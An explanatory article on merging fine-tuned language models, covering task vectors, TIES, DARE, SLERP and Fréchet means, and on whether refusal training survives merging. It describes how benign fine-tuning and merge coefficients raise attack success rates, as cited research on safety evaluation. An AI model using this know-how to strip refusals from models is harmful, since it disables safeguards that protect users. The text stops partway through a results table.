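# Averaging geometry and the survival of safety training in merged language models

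## Merging fine-tuned models and what can happen to their safety training

Model merging combines several trained neural networks into one by arithmetic on their weights, the numbers set during training. It needs no further training, and the merged model takes no more computation to run than any one of the originals. Developers of large language models use it to combine skills that separate teams have trained, and people with little computing power use it to combine models they have downloaded. Many of the original models have had safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or handle them well. A plain average combines the weights that matter for refusals in the same way as all the others. How often the merged model still refuses harmful requests depends on the models, their proportions, and possibly the kind of average, since different kinds rest on different ways of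 measuring the distance between two models.

*Command A* (2025), a report by the AI company Cohere on its language model for businesses, describes merging in production. Separate teams trained experts in code, reasoning, safety and other areas, each with its own data and settings, and Cohere then averaged the experts. This suited skills with very different amounts of data, since code examples can be checked by running them, while safety examples rely more on human annotators. To rebalance the model, Cohere only had to change each expert's share of the average and merge again. Testing took more resources, with some 500 measures informing the final model.

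### Weights, task vectors and merge coefficients

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word. Its weights, usually billions of them, determine those probabilities, and training adjusts the weights until the predictions improve. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights. After a first, very long round of training on general text, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, which shifts the weights a little. When several models are fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, that checkpoint is their base model.

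Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the task vector, which is a fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's weights. To merge two models, one adds their task vectors to the base after multiplying them by a merge coefficient, λ:

merged model = base + λ × (task vector of A + task vector of B)

A model with only two weights is enough to show the arithmetic.

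| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Model A | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Model B | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Task vector of A | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Task vector of B | 0.0 | +0.6 |
| Linear average of A and B | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Base plus both task vectors, λ = 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Base plus both task vectors, λ = 1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

For two models, the linear average and the sum with λ = 0.5 are the same model. With λ = 1, the merge moves in the same direction from the base but twice as far. In general, averaging n models equally means adding their task vectors to the base with a coefficient of 1/n. Ilharco and colleagues chose the coefficient by trying values on held-out data.

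Their experiments also showed that a task vector can encode a behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left the share at 4.8%, so the vector's direction mattered, not just its size.

Whether a task vector includes safety training depends on the base model. If the base is a raw text predictor and only one of two models has had safety training, an equal average halves the change that the training made to the weights. If the base already had safety training, every model being merged starts with it, and merging puts it at risk only through the changes from later fine-tuning. Cohere started all its experts from one model that could already follow general instructions.

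Task vectors can conflict, as on the second weight above, where A moved down and B moved up. Two rules from 2023 deal with this by removing parts of the task vectors. TIES, introduced in *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023), trims each task vector to its largest entries and then picks, for each weight, the sign with the greater total movement across the models. It averages only the entries with that sign, so on the second weight (trimming aside) it would keep B's +0.6 and drop A's −0.2. DARE, introduced in *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), sets a random share p of each task vector's entries to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the expected total the same. Yu and colleagues could drop 90% of the entries, and sometimes 99%, with little loss of ability. Both rules change what goes into the average. If a TIES merge refuses more often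 than a plain average does, the trimming may be the reason, so the comparison is weak evidence about distance.

Many fine-tuned models circulate as LoRA adapters instead of full checkpoints. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the base model's weights unchanged and learns updates to selected weight matrices, each stored as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, two thin matrices of 4096 by 16 hold about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Generalizing the Geometry of Model Merging Through Fréchet Averages* (da Silva, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) stresses that many different pairs of thin matrices have the same product. Averaging the thin matrices therefore gives a different result from averaging the products. The paper also cites earlier work in which merging rules that did well on fully fine-tuned models did much worse on LoRA adapters.

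### Why an average of two models works at all

Averaging works, which is a little surprising. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are, and a neural network's loss has many separate valleys, so the midpoint between two good models could easily lie on a ridge. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) found in *Model soups* that models fine-tuned from one base often seem to share a single valley, or basin. They fine-tuned the image model CLIP 72 times with different settings. The best single model classified 80.38% of ImageNet test pictures correctly, the plain average of all 72 classified 79.97%, and an average that included a model only if it helped on held-out pictures classified 81.03%. On five test sets with unfamiliar kinds of pictures, the plain average beat the best single model, 51.45% to 47.83%. They warned that a high learning rate (large training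 steps) may carry a model into a different basin, where averaging fails.

Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, call the shared base the most important single factor. They give a bound that helps to explain why. Let d be the straight-line distance between two models and L a cap on how sharply the loss curves. Then

loss of the average − average of the two losses ≤ (L/8) × d²

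Halving the distance cuts the worst case to a quarter. Fine-tuning usually keeps the distance small. Yu and colleagues found that it typically changed each weight by less than 0.002, but that continued pre-training on large amounts of text could change weights by around 0.03, at which point DARE stopped working. A shared base also keeps the network's internal units in the same order, so averaging combines weights with corresponding roles.

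None of this guarantees that a merged model will refuse harmful requests. The bound applies to the loss on whichever data is chosen, and a merged model can do well on general text but badly on harmful requests. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of three models and scored general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety separately at each noise level. Scores barely changed until the noise reached a certain level, then collapsed. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the region in which safety held was about as wide as the one for general knowledge. It was much narrower in a Mistral model with 8 billion weights, so that model could lose its refusals while still seeming competent.

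Random noise is a mild test, however. When Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction, a very short step along it ruined every ability they measured. Fine-tuning fell between the two, depending on the data. A merge moves along the differences between fine-tuned models, which are not random either, so a wide basin under noise gives only limited reassurance about merging.

### What safety training does and how fine-tuning weakens it

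Training a model only to predict text teaches it plenty of harmful information but doesn't specifically teach it to withhold any. Developers commonly fine-tune it on harmful requests paired with refusals, or on pairs of answers with the better one marked. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe this safety training as a change of routing, in which the model keeps its internal representation of a harmful request and the training connects that representation to a refusal.

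The usual measure of the result is the attack success rate, or ASR. A tester sends the model a list of harmful requests, a judge (often another language model) marks each answer safe or unsafe, and

ASR = number of unsafe answers ÷ number of harmful requests

If 30 out of 200 requests draw an unsafe answer, the ASR is 15%. Lower is safer, but the figure depends on the list of requests, the judge, and whether an attacker may adapt the prompts to the model. ASRs from different lists are hard to compare. A low ASR can also be a bad sign, because a model that refuses everything or produces gibberish scores zero. Anyone judging a merge therefore also needs a score on harmless tasks. Cohere's safety team had to balance refusing too little against refusing too much.

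Ordinary fine-tuning can raise the ASR sharply even when the data contain nothing harmful. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, on 100 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. Its ASR on HEx-PHI, a standard list of harmful requests, rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, so the training damaged more than safety. The result for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct is harder to attribute to general damage, because its ASR rose from 7.3% to 63.6% while its MMLU score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%.

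The fine-tuning method made a large difference. With LoRA, the same 100 examples left the Llama model's ASR at 2.4%, but 5,000 examples raised it to 44.8%. A downloaded model fine-tuned only on harmless data may therefore have kept nearly all of its safety training or lost most of it.

Researchers disagree about why this happens. One explanation is that certain harmless examples push the weights directly against the safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples that, by one measure, conflicted least with the safety training. The ASR still reached 52.7%, against 76.2% for a random 100, so conflict seems to explain only a minor part of the damage. They propose instead that refusal depends on a few directions in the weights, mostly in the last layers, that small updates easily disturb. One result supporting this is that ten safety examples brought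 the ASR back to 0% after the 100-example fine-tuning, which would be odd if the model had lost the ability to recognise harmful requests.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) adds a theoretical reason for pessimism. Fine-tuning may start at right angles to the safety-sensitive directions and still bend towards them later, because the loss surface is curved. Under the paper's assumptions, the damage grows with the fourth power of training time. A task vector is computed from the final weights, so it includes any such drift. Measuring each model's ASR before merging therefore helps avoid blaming the merge for damage that one of the models already had.

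### The question about geometry

The evidence on whether merging harms safety at all is mixed. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026), ten pairwise merges of task-specific Llama 2 models had an average ASR of 0% on plain requests from AdvBench, another list of harmful requests, at both model sizes tested. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports results for instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B merged back towards their base models in varying proportions. As the base's share grew, scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, fell until they settled near the base's own level of roughly 43–60%. The difference is fairly understandable, because the Llama 2 models had all inherited safety training, while the second set of merges mixed in a model without it. Merging towards the base is the same as shrinking the task vector, so one would expect weaker safety there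 under almost any kind of average.

The question about geometry is narrower. It holds the checkpoints and their proportions fixed and varies only the metric, the rule that gives the distance between two models. The question is whether this changes how often the merged model refuses harmful requests without changing how it treats harmless ones.

An average depends on the metric, the rule for measuring distance. Da Silva and colleagues define a merge as a Fréchet mean, the point with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to the models. With ordinary straight-line distance, the Fréchet mean is the linear average. Another metric can give a different merged model from the same starting models.

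The two questions can have different answers. Merging might weaken refusals badly but equally under every metric. Or the metric might matter for a few fragile models while most merges stay safe under any metric. The Llama 2 result does not distinguish between these possibilities, since no metric could improve on an ASR of zero. A harder test might have shown differences between the metrics.

Cohere came closer to a direct comparison. It tried SLERP, which moves between two models along an arc, and adding task vectors. Neither performed significantly better than the linear average, so Cohere kept the linear average, with proportions it found by manual search. This comparison measured general performance and did not test refusals. Cohere also trained the model further after merging, and reports that this last stage contributed most to the model's ability to respond safely and helpfully. A test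 of the final model would therefore have measured the effects of both the merge and the extra training.

Size can mislead in the same way. In the two-weight example, the merges with λ = 0.5 and λ = 1 use the same models in equal shares and the same straight-line geometry, but the λ = 1 merge is twice as far from the base. If the two merges differed in ASR, the metric could not be the cause.

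## How an average depends on the way distance is measured

The linear average of 2 and 8 is their sum divided by two, which is 5. It is also the number whose squared distances to 2 and 8 have the smallest total. An average defined by distance in this way is called a Fréchet mean, and it also works for things that can't be added.

### The point with the smallest total of squared distances

In *Les éléments aléatoires de nature quelconque dans un espace distancié*, Fréchet (1948) set out to extend statistics to random things that aren't numbers, such as the shape of a thread thrown onto a table or the outline of a human skull. Adding two shapes may have no obvious meaning, but we can often say how far apart they are, so he defined a mean using only distance.

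Take points x₁ to xₙ and give each one a share wᵢ of the average, with the shares adding up to 1. A Fréchet mean is any point m that makes

F(m) = ½ × Σ wᵢ × d(m, xᵢ)²

as small as possible. Here d is the distance, and Σ means adding up over all the points. The ½ has no effect on which m is best and only makes the derivative tidier. The squares do matter: for ordinary numbers, leaving the distances unsquared gives a median instead of a mean.

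With ordinary straight-line distance, d(m, xᵢ)² is (m − xᵢ)², and differentiating gives

F′(m) = Σ wᵢ × (m − xᵢ) = m − Σ wᵢ × xᵢ

The last step holds because the shares add up to 1. The derivative is zero only when m = Σ wᵢ × xᵢ, which is the ordinary weighted mean. The second derivative is 1 everywhere, so this point is the minimum. In several dimensions, the same calculation applies to each coordinate.

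Now suppose that the distance between two positive numbers is the difference between their natural logarithms, |ln a − ln b|. Doubling a number then always moves it the same distance, so 2 is as far from 4 as 4 is from 8. The table compares two candidates for the average of 2 and 8.

| Candidate | Total of squared ordinary distances | Total of squared distances between logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 + 16 = 20 | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |
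| 5 | 9 + 9 = 18 | 0.84 + 0.22 = 1.06 |

Under ordinary distance, 5 is a better average of 2 and 8 than 4 is, but 4 is the best possible average under the logarithmic distance because ln 4 lies halfway between ln 2 and ln 8. Neither answer is more correct in general. If the numbers are growth factors, 4 is probably more useful, since growing twofold and then eightfold has the same result as growing fourfold twice.

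### Geodesics, and the maps between arrows and points

A manifold is a space that looks like ordinary flat space if one zooms in far enough, as the surface of a ball does. A Riemannian manifold also has a rule, called a Riemannian metric, that gives the length of every tiny step and may vary smoothly from place to place. The length of a path is the sum of its tiny steps, and the distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them. A geodesic is a path on which every short enough stretch is the shortest route between its ends. In flat space geodesics are straight lines, and on a sphere they are arcs of great circles, which long-haul flights roughly follow.

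The logarithmic distance fits this description. It assigns a tiny step dx at x the length dx/x, so a step of 0.01 is four times as long at 2 as at 8. Adding up the steps from 2 to 8 gives a distance of ln 8 − ln 2.

Two maps replace addition and subtraction. The exponential map, Exp, turns an arrow into a destination. Exp at p of an arrow v is the point one reaches by leaving p in the direction of v and following the geodesic for the length of v. The logarithm map, Log, goes the other way, so Log at p of q is the arrow at p that leads to q by the shortest route. Pennec, in *Probabilities and Statistics on Riemannian Manifolds*, compares the construction to rolling a sphere along the plane that touches it at p. In flat space the maps are familiar:

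Exp at p of v = p + v

Log at p of q = q − p

On a sphere, Log at a point p fails only at the point opposite p. From the north pole, for example, every direction leads to the south pole after the same distance, so no single arrow gives the shortest route. The opposite point is the cut locus of p, which is roughly the set of points where shortest routes from p stop being unique.

### Finding the mean step by step

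In flat space, the arrows from the mean to the data points cancel out once each is multiplied by its share. The same is true on a Riemannian manifold, with Log in place of subtraction:

Σ wᵢ × (Log at m of xᵢ) = 0

This is the first-order condition for a Fréchet mean. The left side points in the direction in which F falls fastest, so if the arrows did not cancel, a short move along their sum would reduce F, and m could not be the minimum. Log has no single value at points on the cut locus of m, but *Zero Probability of the Cut Locus of a Fréchet Mean* (2025) proves that the cut locus of a Fréchet mean has zero probability. In a finite set of data points with positive shares, therefore, none lies on the cut locus.

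Grove and Karcher (1973), in *How to Conjugate C1-Close Group Actions*, defined the centre of mass by the condition and showed that exactly one point satisfies it inside a small enough ball around the data. Many later writers call this point the Karcher mean. Karcher (2014), in *Riemannian Center of Mass and so called karcher mean*, objected to the name, partly because people who used it ignored the older papers and re-proved their results.

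The condition also suggests a way to compute the mean:

1. Start at some point m, for example one of the data points.
2. Find the arrow from m to each data point, multiply it by that point's share, and add up the results to get one arrow v.
3. Replace m with Exp at m of v.
4. Repeat until v is negligibly short.

In flat space the first step lands on the mean, because m + Σ wᵢ × (xᵢ − m) = Σ wᵢ × xᵢ. One step is also enough with the logarithmic distance, where Log at p of q is p × ln(q/p) and Exp at p of v is p × e^(v/p). To average 2 and 8 starting from 2, we first find the arrow to each number. The arrow to 2 is zero and the arrow to 8 is 2 × ln 4, or about 2.77. Their average is about 1.39, and Exp at 2 of 1.39 is 2 × e^0.69, which is 4.

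Finding the mean in a curved space usually takes several steps, and full steps may not always converge to it. Afsari, Tron and Vidal (2012) proved in *On The Convergence of Gradient Descent for Finding the Riemannian Center* that full steps converge to the mean on a sphere if the data and the starting point all lie in one open hemisphere (half the sphere without its boundary). Negative curvature may require shorter steps. If the curvature is never below −1 and the data lie within distance 1 of some centre, they conjecture that steps up to about 0.48 of a full step converge.

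### Averaging vectors on a sphere

The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have length 1 and meet at a right angle. Their straight-line midpoint is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.707, almost 30% shorter than the original vectors. If distance means the angle between unit vectors, the mean must also have length 1. It is then the midpoint of the arc between them, (0.707, 0.707), at 45° to each original vector.

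The two midpoints point in the same direction, so here the choice of distance affects only the length. Stretching the straight-line midpoint to length 1 gives the arc midpoint. With unequal shares, stretching the straight-line average doesn't give exactly the arc average. If (1, 0) has a share of ¾ and (0, 1) has ¼, the straight-line average is (0.75, 0.25), which lies 18.4° from the first vector. The arc average lies a quarter of the way from the first vector to the second, at 22.5°.

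With three vectors, the iteration can need more than one step. For example, the mean of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) with equal shares is, by symmetry, (0.577, 0.577, 0.577), which is 54.7° from each of them. If the iteration starts at the first vector, the arrow to that vector has zero length, and the arrows to the other two are each 90° long and at right angles to each other. A third of each is 30° long, and together they make an arrow 42.4° long that points straight at the mean but stops short of it.

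| | Current point | Angle from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0, 0) | 54.7° |
| After 1 step | (0.738, 0.477, 0.477) | 12.3° |
| After 2 steps | (0.607, 0.562, 0.562) | 2.1° |
| After 3 steps | (0.582, 0.575, 0.575) | 0.3° |

The calculation stays manageable even when the vectors have a huge number of coordinates. Tavakoli (2026), in *On the existence and non-existence of centres of mass on Hilbert spheres*, shows that if n vectors on a sphere have a single mean, it is a sum of multiples of those vectors. The search for it therefore needs only the dot products between them, and once those are computed, the number of coordinates hardly matters. The spherical mean differs from the ordinary average only in the multiples it uses.

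### Averaging positive definite matrices

A positive definite matrix is a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive. Statisticians use such matrices to describe how widely a cloud of points spreads in each direction. The matrix diag(1, 9), which has 1 and 9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, describes a cloud with a variance of 1 in one direction and 9 in the other. The matrix diag(9, 1) describes the same cloud rotated by 90 degrees. Both matrices have determinant 9.

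The ordinary average is diag(5, 5), with determinant 25. A cloud's area is proportional to the square root of the determinant, so the average cloud has an area two thirds larger than either parent's. That would be odd in some applications, since the parents differ only in direction.

The affine-invariant metric avoids this. Its name refers to the fact that the distance between two matrices stays the same if one re-expresses both in new coordinates, for instance by changing the units on one axis. For diagonal matrices the distance has a simple form:

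d(diag(a₁, a₂), diag(b₁, b₂))² = (ln(a₁/b₁))² + (ln(a₂/b₂))²

This is the logarithmic distance from the first example, applied to each entry. Each entry of the mean is therefore the square root of 1 × 9, which is 3, so the mean is diag(3, 3), with determinant 9.

The first-order condition confirms this. da Silva and colleagues give the formula for Log under this metric, which for diagonal matrices reduces to p × ln(q/p) for each diagonal entry. At diag(3, 3), the arrow to diag(1, 9) is diag(−3.30, 3.30) and the arrow to diag(9, 1) is diag(3.30, −3.30), so they cancel.

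The affine-invariant mean of positive definite matrices with equal determinants has that same determinant, and the spherical mean of unit vectors has unit length. The linear average generally preserves neither property. Whether this makes it worse than the other averages depends on whether the length or the determinant matters for the purpose at hand, which can't be determined from the geometry alone.

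### When there is one mean, and when there are many or none

A Fréchet mean may not exist, and there may be more than one. Fréchet gave an example with no mean, in which probability is spread evenly over the numbers from −1 to 1, excluding zero. The average squared distance keeps falling as one approaches zero, but zero isn't in the space, so no point achieves the minimum. A sphere with finitely many dimensions has no such gaps, and a mean always exists there. Tavakoli shows that a mean can fail to exist on a sphere with infinitely many dimensions.

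Having too many means is the more practical problem. Suppose the data are the north and south poles, with equal shares. Every point on the equator is 90° from both poles, so its squared distances total 90² + 90² = 16,200. At a pole the total is 0² + 180² = 32,400. Every point on the equator minimises F, so there are infinitely many means and no reason to prefer any one of them.

If all the points lie in one open hemisphere, however, there is exactly one mean, and it lies in that hemisphere too. This is a special case of a bound by Afsari (2011), in *Riemannian Lp center of mass*. The mean is unique if the data fit in a ball of radius less than

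½ × min(injectivity radius, π/√Δ)

The injectivity radius is how far one can travel from any point, in any direction, before the route might stop being the only shortest one. Δ is an upper limit on the curvature, and the second term drops out if Δ is zero or negative. On a sphere of radius 1, the injectivity radius is π and the curvature is 1. The bound is therefore π/2, or 90°, the distance from the centre of a hemisphere to its edge.

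Some spaces always give exactly one mean, however far apart the points are. According to *Computing discrete equivariant harmonic maps* (2018), this holds in every Hadamard space as long as the average squared distance is finite, as it always is for finitely many points. A Hadamard manifold is complete (roughly, it has no missing points), has no positive curvature anywhere, and lets one shrink any loop to a point. Flat space qualifies, and so do the positive definite matrices under the affine-invariant metric, as *A Riemannian Generalization of Wilks' Lambda for Testing Differences Among Brain Connectomes* (2025) explains. In these spaces F curves upwards along every geodesic, like a bowl, so it has only one lowest point. F can't curve upwards everywhere on a sphere. Afsari and colleagues cite a theorem that on any compact manifold, which includes every finite-dimensional sphere, the only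 function that never curves downwards along any geodesic is a constant.

The condition about loops matters even without curvature. A circle has no curvature of its own, because measurements along a short piece of it cannot distinguish it from a straight line. Yet two points on a circle may have two means. Groisser (2004) notes in *Newton's method, zeroes of vector fields, and the Riemannian center of mass* that the midpoint of each of the two arcs between the points satisfies the local condition. If the arcs differ in length, only the midpoint of the shorter one is the Fréchet mean, but the iteration could stop at either.

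Afsari and colleagues give an example in which the iteration stops at the wrong point. The data are points at 72° and −72° on a circle, with shares of ¼ and ¾. The Fréchet mean is at −36°, but the arrows also cancel at −126°, because the shortest route from there to 72° passes through 180°. Starting from 72°, a full step lands exactly on −36°. A step 11/6 as long lands on −126°, and the iteration stops there even though F is more than twice as large as at the true mean. F still falls during that step, so a decrease in F does not show that the iteration has found the mean. For widely spread data, it helps to run the iteration from several starting points and compare the final values of F.

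### Changing the metric and having curvature are different things

People often describe any average other than the linear one as an average on a curved space, but the examples above show that an average can differ from the linear one even when the space is flat.

A new metric can leave every average where it was. The mildest change is a fixed stretch, such as counting differences in the second coordinate a hundred times as much as differences in the first. This greatly changes the distance between (0, 0) and (4, 2), but their mean is still (2, 1), because that point separately minimises each coordinate's contribution to the sum of squared distances. Karcher notes that the ordinary mean is the same for any Euclidean metric, which includes stretches along slanted axes.

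The average changes only if the metric varies from place to place, as the logarithmic one does, but a space with such a metric can still be flat. Replacing each positive number by its logarithm turns the logarithmic distance into ordinary distance on a line, so that space has no curvature. The matrix example is flat for the same reason, since diagonal matrices behave like pairs of positive numbers. Curvature appears only when the matrices don't all become diagonal in the same coordinates. Averaging their logarithms then generally gives a different result from the affine-invariant mean.

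Demonstrating curvature takes the third vector, because the two vectors at a right angle and their mean all lie on one circle. In flat space, one can average three points by taking the midpoint of the first two and then moving a third of the way to the last. On the sphere, the same steps give (0.612, 0.612, 0.5), which is 5.3° from the true mean, and starting with a different pair gives a different answer. No relabelling of the points can remove this disagreement, although a relabelling does remove everything unusual about the logarithmic distance.

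A circle is a straight line on which points a full turn apart count as the same point, which makes it a simple case of the quotient spaces that come up later. Its second mean is due entirely to this identification, not to a varying metric or curvature.

Curvature also affects how much an average moves when the data change slightly. Afsari (2009), in *Means and Averaging on Riemannian Manifolds*, argues that positive curvature can make the mean very sensitive to noise. In flat space, shifting two points by the same amount in the same direction shifts their mean by that amount too. On a sphere, if two points on the equator are 160° apart and both move 1° north, their mean moves 5.7° north. It moves 1.15° if the points are 60° apart, and 1.004° if they are 10° apart.

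The effect of a varying metric also shrinks as the points get closer together. The mean of 2 and 8 is 5 under ordinary distance and 4 under logarithmic distance, but for 4.9 and 5.1 the two means are 5 and about 4.999. The logarithmic metric is nearly constant over such a short interval, and a constant metric gives the ordinary mean. But this reasoning assumes that all the points share a single smooth metric. If each point has its own metric, as in averages based on Fisher information, the mean can be well away from the midpoint even when the points are close together.

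## Straight-line and spherical averages of model weights

A language model's weights form one long vector, so a merge can use the midpoint of an arc instead of the straight-line midpoint, as with (1, 0) and (0, 1). For those two vectors, the straight-line midpoint was almost 30% shorter than the arc midpoint. For two language models fine-tuned from the same base, the difference is usually far too small to matter when the vectors are measured from zero. It is large when they are measured from the base model, but then the spherical average works mostly like a linear merge with a larger merge coefficient.

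### SLERP for two models

SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, comes from computer animation, where Ken Shoemake introduced it in 1985 to rotate objects smoothly. For two vectors a and b with an angle Ω between them, the formula is

SLERP(a, b; t) = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] × a + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] × b

The number t runs from 0, which gives a, to 1, which gives b. Halfway, the two coefficients are equal and the formula simplifies to

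SLERP(a, b; ½) = (linear average of a and b) / cos(Ω/2)

An equal-weight SLERP merge is therefore the linear average multiplied by 1/cos(Ω/2). This factor is 1.41 for vectors at a right angle and 1.015 for vectors 20° apart.

At other values of t, the proportions also change a little. *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* (2026), which studies vectors used in image and text search, compares SLERP with a linear average rescaled to length 1. Both trace the same arc, SLERP at constant speed and the rescaled average at a varying one, so trying every value of t covers the same directions either way. For two perpendicular vectors, SLERP with t = ¼ has coefficients of 0.924 and 0.383, which are the same as linear shares of 71% and 29% multiplied by 1.31. Someone who already tunes the shares and the merge coefficient of a linear merge can therefore reach any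 model that SLERP produces from the same two vectors.

Implementations differ in how they scale the weights, which matters for reproducing a merge. *Querit-Reranker* (2026), which merges versions of a model that reorders search results, puts the original weights straight into the formula. *SimMerge* (2026) first scales the weights in each layer to length 1. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) does the same for each tensor (a single matrix or list of weights) and afterwards restores the original length. These versions give the same direction when the two vectors have the same length. When the lengths differ a lot, scaling first gives the shorter vector more influence than it would have unscaled.

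When a spherical merge works tensor by tensor, each tensor has its own angle and so its own stretch. A linear merge would need a separate coefficient for each tensor to match this exactly.

When Ω is close to zero, so is sin Ω, and dividing by it becomes numerically unstable. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025), which merges a model that reasons at length with one that answers quickly, therefore switches to linear interpolation for tensors that point in nearly the same direction. Many SLERP merges of language models may be partly or entirely linear for this reason.

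### More than two models on a sphere

The SLERP formula takes only two vectors. One way round this is to chain it, merging the first two models, then merging the result with the third, and so on. *Querit-Reranker* does this with

tᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight given to model i. On a sphere the result depends on the order, as it did for the three vectors at right angles in the previous section, where the last vector counted for less. The effect shrinks with the angles and would be negligible for models that point in nearly the same direction.

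The spherical Karcher mean treats all the models alike. Wang, Ye and Yin (2026), in *Functionality-Oriented LLM Merging on the Fisher-Rao Manifold*, compute it separately for each block of weights, such as a layer. With angles in radians, the procedure is:

1. Divide each model's version of the block by its length, which leaves a set of unit vectors.
2. Find the mean of those unit vectors with the iteration from the previous section. On a sphere, Log at p of q = (θ / sin θ) × (q − cos θ × p), where θ is the angle between p and q, and Exp at p of v = cos|v| × p + sin|v| × v/|v|, where |v| is the length of v.
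3. Multiply the mean by a representative length, such as the average length of the original blocks.

The procedure needs no training data. Its last step restores length that a linear average would have lost, so if the merge beats a linear average, the improvement may come from the restored length alone.

### The choice of origin

A spherical average depends heavily on where the sphere is centred. SLERP on complete weights uses spheres centred on zero, while SLERP on task vectors uses spheres centred on the base model. Linear averaging gives the same merge whether one averages complete weights or averages task vectors and adds the result to the base.

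Models fine-tuned from one base lie in almost the same direction from the origin, because fine-tuning changes the weights so little. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) measured this for two fine-tuned versions of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small chat model from Google. In every layer, the cosine of the angle between the fine-tuned weights and the base weights was above 0.99987, which means the angle was below about 0.016 radians, or 0.9°. For two models separated by that angle, the linear midpoint is only about 0.003% shorter than the arc midpoint.

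Even a 0.003% gap might matter if refusals depend on tiny changes to the weights, so it helps to compare the gap with the distance between the two models. For small angles and equal lengths, the gap between the linear and SLERP midpoints is Ω/8 times that distance, or about 0.2% here. Such a small difference may well be why Cohere found no significant gain from SLERP in general performance.

The same two models lie in nearly perpendicular directions from the base. Choudhary and colleagues found a cosine of 0.011 between the two task vectors, an angle of 89.4°. For two task vectors of equal length at exactly 90°, SLERP gives each a coefficient of 1/√2, or 0.707, where a linear average gives 0.5. The SLERP merge therefore moves in the same direction from the base as the linear average, but 41% further.

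In the two-weight example from the first section, with a base at (1.0, 2.0) and models at (1.4, 1.8) and (1.0, 2.6), the angle between the two models is 17° measured from zero and 117° measured from the base.

| Merge | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Linear average | 1.200 | 2.200 |
| SLERP on complete weights | 1.213 | 2.224 |
| SLERP on task vectors | 1.380 | 2.380 |
| Base plus both task vectors, λ = 1 | 1.400 | 2.400 |

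SLERP on the task vectors gives the same model as adding them with λ = 0.95. This model is close to the plain sum and far from the other SLERP merge, even though both SLERP merges apply the same formula to the same models.

The coefficients differ by a larger factor when more models are merged. If n task vectors have equal lengths and are at right angles to one another, a linear average multiplies each by 1/n and the spherical Karcher mean multiplies each by 1/√n.

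| Number of models | Coefficient, linear | Coefficient, spherical | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.707 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.577 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.447 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.316 | 3.16 |

A larger coefficient could strengthen or weaken refusals, depending on the base model and the task vectors. If the base is a raw text predictor and one task vector contains the safety training, a larger coefficient preserves more of that training. If the base already refuses harmful requests and later fine-tuning weakened its refusals, task vectors from that fine-tuning carry more of that weakening into the merge when the coefficient is larger. SLERP on task vectors could therefore look safer than a linear average in one experiment and less safe in another, and a linear merge with λ = 0.707 would probably have given the same results.

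A merge described only as "SLERP" could have averaged either complete weights or task vectors. In Arcee AI's *mergekit*, a toolkit people have used to merge thousands of models, the plain SLERP method takes two models and requires the user to name one of them as the "base model". Here the term doesn't mean the checkpoint from which both were fine-tuned. NuSLERP can work on task vectors if the user supplies a base. A base is also optional in Multi-SLERP, which merges several models. The Karcher method ignores any base model, so it averages complete weights.

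*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) was an early use of SLERP in safety-related training. It combined several copies of Google's Gemma 7B trained by reinforcement learning, in which a reward model trained on human preferences scores the answers. Models that reach high reward tend to drift away from the starting model, which can make them forget skills or exploit flaws in the reward. *WARP* merged the copies by applying SLERP to their task vectors, then moved the result part of the way back to the starting model in a straight line. It repeated the whole cycle from the new model and reported higher reward for a given amount of drift.

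When two copies are merged in equal shares, with one angle for the whole task vector, the SLERP merge and the linear average lie on the same straight line from the starting model. If the task vectors are at right angles, stepping back to 0.707 of the SLERP merge's distance from the starting model gives exactly the linear average. Stepping back along the line therefore produces the same models with either method, except that SLERP starts from further out. WARP's gains may owe more to the repeated training and the chance to choose the distance than to SLERP's curved path.

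### Refusals after linear and SLERP merges

Choudhary and colleagues trained one of the two Gemma models to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale, using about 9,000 examples from the CARES dataset. They trained the other to refuse jailbreaks, prompts worded to get around safety training, using 262,000 examples from the WildJailbreak dataset. Both runs updated all the weights and used the same learning rate and number of passes through the data. The researchers then merged the two models in equal shares with mergekit, using four methods.

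| Model | Correct harm grades | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
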